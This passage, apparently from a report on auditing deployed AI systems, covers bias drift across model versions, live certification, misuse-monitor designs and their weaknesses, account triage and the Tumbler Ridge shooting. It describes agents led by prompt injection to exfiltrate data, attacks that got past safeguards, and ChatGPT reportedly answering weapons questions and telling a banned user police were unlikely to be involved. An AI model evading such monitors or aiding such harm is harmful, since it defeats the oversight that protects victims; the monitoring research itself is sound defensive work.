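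The preference for elite universities itself persisted, appearing in all sixteen runs with the original pitch. When six models each judged six different pitches, it was statistically supported in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini uses the preference to show that a bias can outlast the evidence for it, without claiming that the preference is unfair. Because the bias belongs to a whole class of models and an audit result describes only one of them, Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class.

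Providers give customers little help in tracking model changes. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of six companies. The companies' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from zero to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement, although their general policies promised six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses, so a customer who missed the announcement could go on relying on an audit of a model they were no longer using.

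Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that rent models:

- Pin the system to one model version if the provider allows it, and log which model produced each response.
- Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint as a reason to audit again.
- Audit the decision itself as well as the amount, because bias can move from one to the other.
- Document the audit's own set-up, including the prompt and the rules for the outcome, to separate changes in the measurement from changes in the model.

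These routines would not catch every change. The elite preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while the model name in the log stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so he cannot say whether the rise was a real change or noise. Organisations would therefore do well to rerun a fixed set of tests on a schedule, even when the provider has announced nothing.

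The study covers one task, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The study is most relevant to discrimination by deployers. It is still unknown how quickly a finding about safeguards against fraud or cyberattacks expires, and users who look for weaknesses could make it expire sooner.

### Keeping a verdict current

Facchini's second routine is an event-triggered check, one of three kinds that Brundage and colleagues propose to match audits to the speed of change. Their *periodic* reviews cover governance, safety culture, security and the approvals a model needs before release. *Event-triggered* reviews follow training runs, releases and incidents, and test whether the company applied its safeguards and made sound decisions about risk. *Automated* monitoring tracks live behaviour and changes in configuration, and raises an alert when the system departs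 from the state the auditor certified.

Besides speed of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how serious the risk is, how uncertain the evidence is and how much confidence the audit should provide. The lead auditor has to combine the results, because one result may explain a problem found in another. A sudden rise in successful fraud attempts, for example, might result from a release that managers approved too quickly.

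The same paper proposes *live certification*, under which a verdict stays valid only while certain conditions hold. The certificate lists those conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model. The company keeps up-to-date records of them. After a material change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. A simpler alternative is to give every certificate an expiry date.

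Suppose an auditor certifies a chatbot's safeguards against fraud, assuming that customers use it through the company's own app, where a filter checks every message. If the company then sells direct access to the same model without the filter, the certificate no longer covers every way people use it. A certificate that named only the model version would still appear valid.

Other industries already work on similar principles. Organisations with information security certificates must maintain their safeguards continuously, and aviation companies must apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. AI companies update their products far more often, and the effects can be subtle. Live certification depends partly on companies announcing changes in advance, but OpenAI and Mistral have shortened their notice periods, which is a reason not to rely on announcements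 alone. A tamper-evident log of configuration changes would let auditors check the announcements.

### Which changes should reopen an audit

Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding when an error is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not agreed on what should trigger a new certification. Two provisions of EU law refer to significant changes but set no measurable threshold for them. Article 12 refers to a "substantial modification", and the 2026 amendment lets the AI Office reopen a case it closed on the basis of a company's commitments if there has been a "material change" in the facts.

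Reopening the audit only when a new model version is released would be easy to enforce, but it would miss important changes. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same parameters. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model. Reopening the audit after every configuration change would catch both, but it could leave a certificate under review almost permanently. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting.

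Auditors could instead measure a system's behaviour and reopen the audit when it shifts by more than a set limit. Facchini's data showed that five of GPT-4.1's nine effects had changed by less than 0.2, but could not show that any had changed by less than 0.1, even with 5,400 requests in each run. Auditors who set a strict limit therefore need to test much more, or they will often be unable to say whether a finding still holds.

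The right limit also depends on the harm. If a new filter lets through one more dangerous request in every 100,000, the difference may be negligible for spam but unacceptable for biological weapons. A system may need reassessment even if it hasn't changed, and Owotogbe and colleagues include newly discovered attack methods among the reasons.

They also suggest limiting the work by having each reassessment identify which earlier conclusions a change may have affected. A new fraud filter would then reopen the finding on fraud but not the one on the company's governance. This works only if the auditor recorded which conditions each finding depended on.

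Someone still has to judge whether a change is material, and a company that wants to keep its certificate has a reason to say it isn't. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate define in advance which changes count as material. The threshold might be wrong, but the company could not renegotiate it after making a change.

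## Detecting misuse in live use

The detection step in the audit loop narrows millions of sessions to a number that people can investigate. It relies mostly on monitors, which differ in how much they process, how quickly they react and what they cost to run. The most detailed recent tests cover misuse by users, mainly for cyberattacks and weapons, so they are weaker evidence about detecting political surveillance or romance fraud. Detecting discrimination by deployers calls for statistical tests across groups instead.

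### What a monitor consists of

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a study from the University of Oxford, describe a monitor by three parts:

- its *view*, the part of the record it reads, such as the latest message or the whole conversation
- its *cadence*, how often it makes a judgement, such as after every message or only after the AI system acts
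- its *scoring function*, which turns what it has read into a number for how suspicious the activity is

The operator then chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag at the first message whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags.

View and cadence largely determine the cost. A monitor built on a language model pays for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes:

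cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × tokens written)

Both token counts are totals over all the monitor's judgements. In a conversation of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 100 messages, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. Operators can avoid much of the repeated computation by storing and reusing earlier results, but the compute needed for rereading is a main reason why designs that use less compute exist.

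### Monitors that read text

A *text classifier* is a model trained only to sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind for Anthropic's Claude models. The system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

That system judged users' prompts and the model's replies separately, but a reply can look harmless to a classifier that has not read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it. It checks the reply in batches of tokens while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway. People paid to break the safeguards found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as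 before, but they found only two in the new classifier, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The change also made the system use about 50% more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a *cascade*, a two-stage design like that of Akpinar and colleagues' detectors. A first classifier that used little computation passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because it did not refuse requests itself. Together with other optimisations, the cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Screening all traffic still took 77% of the remaining computation, so they replaced the first classifier with a probe, which needs much less. The final system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It screened for content about chemical, biological,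 radiological and nuclear weapons, which is a fairly narrow range for a classifier to recognise.

The alternative is to use a general *language model as reader*. The operator gives the model a written policy and asks whether a text breaks it. This suits auditors whose criteria are still developing, because they can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, with no new training. But a reader about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

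### Probes on a model's internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to recognise harmful content from these numbers. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared their main probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google language model used to read requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much and had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Both missed 8.58% of the attacks in short prompts.

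The researchers combined the probe and the reader by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. They treated cases below the lower threshold as harmless and cases above the upper one as harmful, and sent only the uncertain cases in between to the reader. With about 8% of cases going to the reader, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

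A basic probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The main probe, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest result, missed 3%. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also worked, but it increased the compute needed for training 22-fold. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

In both the Anthropic and the Google system, the probe works best when backed by a text monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a probe that can compete without one. Their Iris Cyber Probe, described in November 2026, monitors Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe has only about 350,000 adjustable parameters. It produces a harm score at every token and carries a compact memory forward, so each score also reflects earlier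 messages.

Developers often give a probe one training label for a whole turn or conversation, but Alfano and colleagues used more detailed labels. They had a language model divide each session's record, or *trace*, into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. The model then labelled the chunks one by one under a policy on cyber misuse, producing just over a million training labels. In a matched comparison, chunk labels made a probe much better at locating harm within a trace, while whole-trace labels made it slightly better at deciding whether a trace contained any harm.

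The researchers compared the probe with three general language models used as text monitors on 6,282 new traces. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set. Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed best of the three text monitors at these thresholds.

| Result on the test traces | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
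| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful traces detected when the limit was 1% | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the two monitors found nearly the same share of harmful sessions, but the probe was better at locating the harm within them. Locating the harm matters more to a provider that wants to interrupt a harmful reply than to an auditor who only needs to know which sessions to open. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe also found clearly more harmful sessions.

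The comparison may favour the probe. The same labelling process produced the training and test labels, so the probe could learn how that process assigned labels, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy and one attempt at each chunk. On a separate set of single requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false positives. When the researchers replayed attacks that had already got past Beam's safeguards, the probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not show how well it would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

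With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of throughput (the amount of text the service can produce in a given time) when the probe ran on a fifth graphics processor (GPU), separate from the four that ran the model. Because of the extra GPU, output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the original four, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe needs only about 700,000 operations per token, compared with an estimated 208 billion for Kimi K3. Much of the delay comes from scheduling and from holding back each token until it has a score.

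A probe like this is specific to one model and one policy. It also needs the model's activations, so an outside auditor cannot run it on a closed model without the provider's cooperation.

### Monitors that remember earlier sessions

Misuse spread over many sessions is harder to catch than misuse within one. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared detectors on 336 scenarios that mixed attacks with harmless conversations. A detector that judged each session separately was right in 96.2% of its flags but found only 44.6% of the attacks. Their own detector found 75.0%. It keeps a running list, across sessions, of the potentially harmful components the model has supplied to each account, and flags the account when the list covers enough of a known type of attack. Because it records what the model produced, it does not depend on the user's stated purpose, but it can only recognise types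 of attack that experts have described in advance.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) extended the monitor's history across accounts. A standard monitor scores each request, and software groups the request with similar ones from other users. A language model reads the most suspicious examples in a group only when a request looks suspicious enough or related evidence has built up. About 99% of requests therefore face almost no extra delay.

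Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the monitor with a history caught 81–87% of the attacks while flagging 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the monitor with a history caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.5%. The monitor with a history also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. On a real service, the proportion of harmful traffic may be far smaller than in either test.

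Keeping a history also intrudes on privacy, because the provider has to store and link records of people who have done nothing wrong. Methods that summarise use without anyone reading individual conversations can reduce that intrusion.

The designs compare as follows. Their accuracy figures come from different tests, so they cannot be ranked directly.

| Design | Accuracy | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
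| Text classifier | Very few false alarms on a narrow subject | Can check a reply while the model writes it | 23.7% extra in 2025; far less in later cascades |
| Language model as reader | Good at picking out harmful sessions; weaker than the Iris probe at locating the harm | Usually waits for a complete message or passage | Up to double the cost of the service |
| Probe | Close to a reader, and sometimes better, on the task it was trained for | Can score every token | Very little computation, but some loss of throughput or extra hardware |
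| History across sessions | 75.0% of attacks found, against 44.6% without a history | Almost none for about 99% of requests | Storage, linked records and occasional calls to a reader |

### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor may flag the right sessions too late. Once an agent has emailed stolen data to a criminal, nobody can recall it, so a later flag helps the investigation but does not protect the victim.

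Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark to measure timing. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and covers two kinds of misuse. In multi-step tasks, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of requests. In *prompt injection*, the harmful instruction comes from outside the conversation, such as from an email the agent reads. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and others in which the agent refuses.

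For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending employees an email that tricks them into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 sends the stolen data to the attacker. A first flag at message 40 would count. A first flag at message 1 would not, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet, nor would one at message 71, because the data has already been sent.

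The study tested 17 monitor configurations. One standard measure of a monitor's quality is the AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The table shows how four monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model, performed on the multi-step tasks. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

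| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Neither the AUC nor the share of transcripts flagged depends on where a flag falls in the transcript, so a flag on the opening message counts as much as one during the theft. The monitors lost credit almost entirely for early flags, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of these four monitors, the one with the highest AUC had the worst timing, mostly because it flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it.

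How much an early flag matters depends on its purpose. A slightly early flag may protect a victim as well as one raised on time, and when the researchers allowed a margin of four messages, the timing scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early flag is less useful for an audit, because an investigator who opens the record at that point may find no breach. If the provider has already cut off the session, nobody will learn whether a breach would have followed.

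The prompt injection results showed more clearly why a monitor should judge what the agent does. The monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's action reached an AUC of 0.985, and 95% of its first flags fell inside a window that was typically two messages wide. The one that judged intent scored 0.52, little better than guessing. The harmless transcripts also contained malicious instructions, which the agent had refused, so only the agent's behaviour separated them from the harmful ones.

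On most of the models tested, even monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of transcripts from multi-step tasks in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, but an auditor who wants to know how often customers attempt fraud might count them as correct. Auditors therefore have to specify whether the audit criterion covers attempts.

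The timing results are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, Gemma's timing scores on multi-step tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The data is also synthetic. One language model wrote the agents' messages, and language models marked where each window opened in the multi-step tasks. When a different model relabelled 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same message as the original label in 67.5% of cases.

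By a different measure, the Iris Cyber Probe was late more often than early. Its first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful traces, before it in 10%, and after it in 28%. The probe did not flag the remaining 6%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a monitor with good accuracy and timing can produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. The *base rate* is the share of all activity that is in fact misuse. Suppose it is 1 trace in 10,000, and a monitor detects 93% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless traces, which is close to the Iris probe's performance in its main test. Out of a million traces:

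- 100 are misuse, and the monitor flags 93 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 50,000 of them.
- Only 93 of roughly 50,100 flags are right, or about 0.2%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When misuse is very rare, the share of flags that are correct is close to *db*/*f*, where *d* is the detection rate, *b* is the rate of misuse and *f* is the false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate then nearly doubles this share, while raising the detection rate from 93% to 100% increases it only from 0.19% to 0.20%.

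A second monitor that checks every flag helps much more. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 84 true flags and 500 false ones remain, so 14% of the remaining flags are true. Human reviewers then examine fewer than 600 cases instead of 50,000, but the system misses 16 of the 100 cases of misuse instead of seven.

This calculation assumes the two monitors make mistakes independently, but both might flag a security lecturer's exercises as an attack. If the second monitor kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 5,000 would remain and only 1.6% of flags would be correct. Two monitors that work differently are therefore more useful than two similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals, which is a reason to combine them.

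The result also depends heavily on the base rate. With the same two monitors, and independent errors, it changes as follows:

| Base rate | Correct flags after one monitor | Correct flags after both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1.6% |

For this reason, Pramod and colleagues advise against judging monitors by measures that depend on how much misuse a benchmark contains. On a balanced set of scenarios, 96.2% of the flags from Isak and Dressman's session-by-session detector were correct. If half of the scenarios were attacks, its false positive rate was about 1.8%. At a base rate of one attack in 10,000, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

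The 5% false positive rate in the example may be too high for everyday traffic, because Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on harmless traces chosen to be challenging. At the same threshold, the Iris probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At that rate, a million traces would produce about 5,600 false flags, and 1.6% of all flags would be correct before any second check. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the same sessions, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token.

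A provider cannot work out the base rate of misuse from its flags alone, because they leave out the misuse that the monitor missed. Auditors can estimate it by examining a random sample of all traffic, but if misuse is rare, the sample must be very large. If 1 in 10,000 traces involved misuse, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one case on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

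## What happens after a flag

When a monitor flags an account, someone has to decide whether the flag is right, who is behind the account and what to do about it. Even when the monitor is correct, misuse can continue if a reviewer dismisses the flag or a banned offender opens another account.

### Triage and human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations about violence. Its software flags them with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares content with the digital fingerprints of known harmful material. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy or escalate the case. In a limited number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured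 criteria.

Triage determines which flags people read first. Software does much of the ranking, using scores and thresholds that staff chose. If it ranks a serious case too low, a reviewer may reach it too late or never open it.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) presents one way of ranking accounts. It scores 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact.

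Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the risk score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program, and the three factors are 0, 0.9 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their product is 0, but their average is 0.5, which is high enough to get someone's attention. An additive score therefore works well for choosing what to read first, but it is a poor basis for a ban because someone who meant no harm can score highly.

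The study also found that some familiar warning signs are weak indicators of risk. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), and the number of attack techniques correlated only weakly with the full score (r = 0.27). The state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. But the group scored 100 because it had AI carry out a long chain of steps with little human help.

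The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used AI for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This finding is partly circular, because the scoring system gives such techniques a high weight.

After triage, a human reviewer decides whether the user broke a rule. If the reviewer wrongly clears an offender, the harm continues. If the reviewer wrongly finds a breach, a novelist or a security tester may lose an account they need for work.

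### Linking accounts and identifying who is behind them

Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same person or group. They can compare the accounts' devices, network addresses, payment details and repeated instructions. No match is conclusive, since a family may share a computer and thousands of strangers may use the same virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location. Investigators who link accounts wrongly can get an innocent person banned, but missing a link leaves part of an operation running.

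OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how a few accounts can lead investigators to a wider network. They began with AI-generated social media posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The account holders wrote their prompts in Russian, used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on Russia, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. One account holder had logos made for a dozen Telegram channels about Western countries and Türkiye, which connected the accounts to the wider network.

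Investigators also checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to named experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of a Slavic word for "traffic light".

OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". Some traces suggested that a handful of real people in Israel had also represented the institute, but the company could not determine how they were connected to the operators. It could ban the accounts without knowing this, since they had used fake identities to deceive the public. Publicly naming a culprit requires stronger evidence, because a mistake could damage an innocent person's reputation or lead a government to blame the wrong country.

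The account holder may be a victim, as with the stolen API key. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter an organisation's cloud account. The intruder then switched on AI services and asked for more computing power.

### Choosing a response

Providers can combine several responses. Companies publish little about who makes each decision, so some of the decision-makers in the table are inferred from the companies' general descriptions.

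| Response | Who decides | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or ended chat | Software, under rules set by staff | Signs of harmful intent in a conversation | A harmless user loses help; an offender learns what the monitor notices |
| Restriction | Software or a reviewer | Risky activity that could also be legitimate | A security tester or scientist cannot work |
| Ban | A trained reviewer | A confirmed breach of policy | An innocent customer loses access; an offender moves elsewhere |
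| Notice to victims | An investigator | An identifiable victim and a reliable link to the harm | A false alarm causes distress; silence leaves the victim exposed |
| Sharing with other companies | A threat intelligence team | Technical details that others can check | Several companies repeat the same error |
| Referral to police | Senior reviewers, sometimes executives | A credible risk of serious harm | An innocent person faces the police; a late referral may cost lives |

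The milder responses are becoming more automatic. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence. Repeated cases may lead to a temporary account pause. Guru and colleagues describe a different restriction for cybersecurity, in which Anthropic sends requests that could serve either attack or defence through a verification programme so that security professionals can continue their work.

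A ban stops only what the offender does on that service. After OpenAI banned the Russian accounts, Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website was still online. Most of the website's content had not come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI could expose it but not remove it.

The people whose names the institute had used also had an interest in being told. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts named on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute. A provider that examines only its own chat logs could easily overlook such victims.

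Sharing evidence can stop offenders from moving to a competitor. Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators and findings from its investigations with partners in government and industry, according to Guru and colleagues. A recipient should still check the evidence against its own records before acting, or one company's mistaken ban could shut someone out of several services.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

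On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes court documents in which the flag was labeled "gun violence activity and planning". The software applied this label to suspected activity, and people still had to judge whether an attack was likely.

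O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered both banning the account and referring it to police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to police because it found no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

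The parties dispute how OpenAI reached that decision. British Columbia is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The claim rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it.

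The ban also failed to keep her off the service. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public, although the company had a system for detecting people who return after a ban. According to court documents described by NPR, she had opened it on the same device. The lawsuit alleges that she asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and gun modifications between June 2025 and February 2026, and that ChatGPT told her the ban was probably not a police matter, since nobody had contacted her.

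Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. NPR reports that police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The plaintiffs argue that this history might have helped officers recognise the danger in a report from OpenAI. But police did not prevent the attack despite the serious warnings they already had.

### What changed afterwards

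O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 set out a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI can find an imminent risk even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Under the new rule, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

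According to the letter, some of these changes were made "several months" earlier. Global News asked OpenAI when they took effect and got no answer. If the new rule was in force before February, a review of closed cases might have alerted police to the account in time.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said the company had agreed to look again at earlier cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

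OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. Readers therefore can't tell from the total whether the new rule leads to more reports of dangerous people or mainly to more reports of harmless ones.

OpenAI has resisted releasing records related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the provincial attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company also challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. In December, it lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret, according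 to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss the lawsuits, citing users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas.

### When to tell the police

The case for earlier referral is that a missed attack can kill many people, which is worse than the real harm a mistaken police visit can do. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues for a legal duty to report. She compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. As of May 2026, AI companies in Canada had no comparable duty. She believes companies that set their own reporting thresholds will tend to do nothing.

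Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low threshold for referring users to the police would encourage companies to watch users more closely and expose some to police investigations. The same reasoning could extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle those too. He wants companies to publish their referral standards and the number of referrals they make each year, and governments to set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict.

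Choosing between a strict rule and a broad one is hard. Suppose, for example, that a company's service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack.

| | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless users referred | 1 in 1,000,000, or about 500 | 1 in 100,000, or about 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | about 5% | about 0.8% |

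The broad rule finds 15 more planners but also reports about 4,500 more harmless people to the police, or 300 for each additional planner. Some people would accept that many false reports to prevent a massacre. But police might respond more slowly to each report if more than 99% were false, and a visit from armed officers can endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

Better evidence can improve the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms more than a lower threshold can. Requiring a stated target, means and timing was a poor test because someone may plan an attack without telling a chatbot all three. Dropping that requirement lets reviewers give weight to other signs, such as months of preparation. Giansante describes reported discussions between Canadian officials and OpenAI about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That could filter out some false alarms before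 they reach the police, but more strangers would read private conversations.

To determine where the threshold should be, someone would have to examine all the flagged accounts, including those whose owners never hurt anyone, rather than a single terrible case. A review like the one Solomon requested could show how many more people would have been reported under the new rule, and police follow-up could show how many had posed a real danger.

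### What published misuse reports can show

Providers' reports prove that they caught some misuse, and often contain details that help others recognise the same methods. But the reports cannot show how much misuse the providers missed. A company that bans 1,000 offenders would publish the same number whether it had found 80% of 1,250 or 1% of 100,000.

The most quoted figure from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is that 560 of the 832 accounts studied (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, such as by writing malware. The longer study shows that these 560 accounts were specifically involved in malware development. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about their techniques, so the sample probably favours offenders who left a lot of evidence. ThePERCENTAGE is not a share of all Claude users, all banned accounts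 or even all accounts banned for cyberattacks.

The trend in the study is also hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Reported misuse can therefore rise when a company improves its monitors and look low when it neglects them.

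The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' AI tools. It describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems in which several AI agents work together. The May 2026 edition also drew on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Evidence from victims' networks can reveal attacks that a model provider's monitors missed. But organisations that hire Mandiant are not a random sample of victims, so these investigations cannot be used to estimate how often monitors miss misuse.

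Companies also have commercial reasons to publish some stories and not others. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post about the November findings, also promotes Google's AI security service. The findings may still be accurate, but Google has a reason to emphasise threats that its products address. Few companies would volunteer a case in which their staff ignored a good warning.

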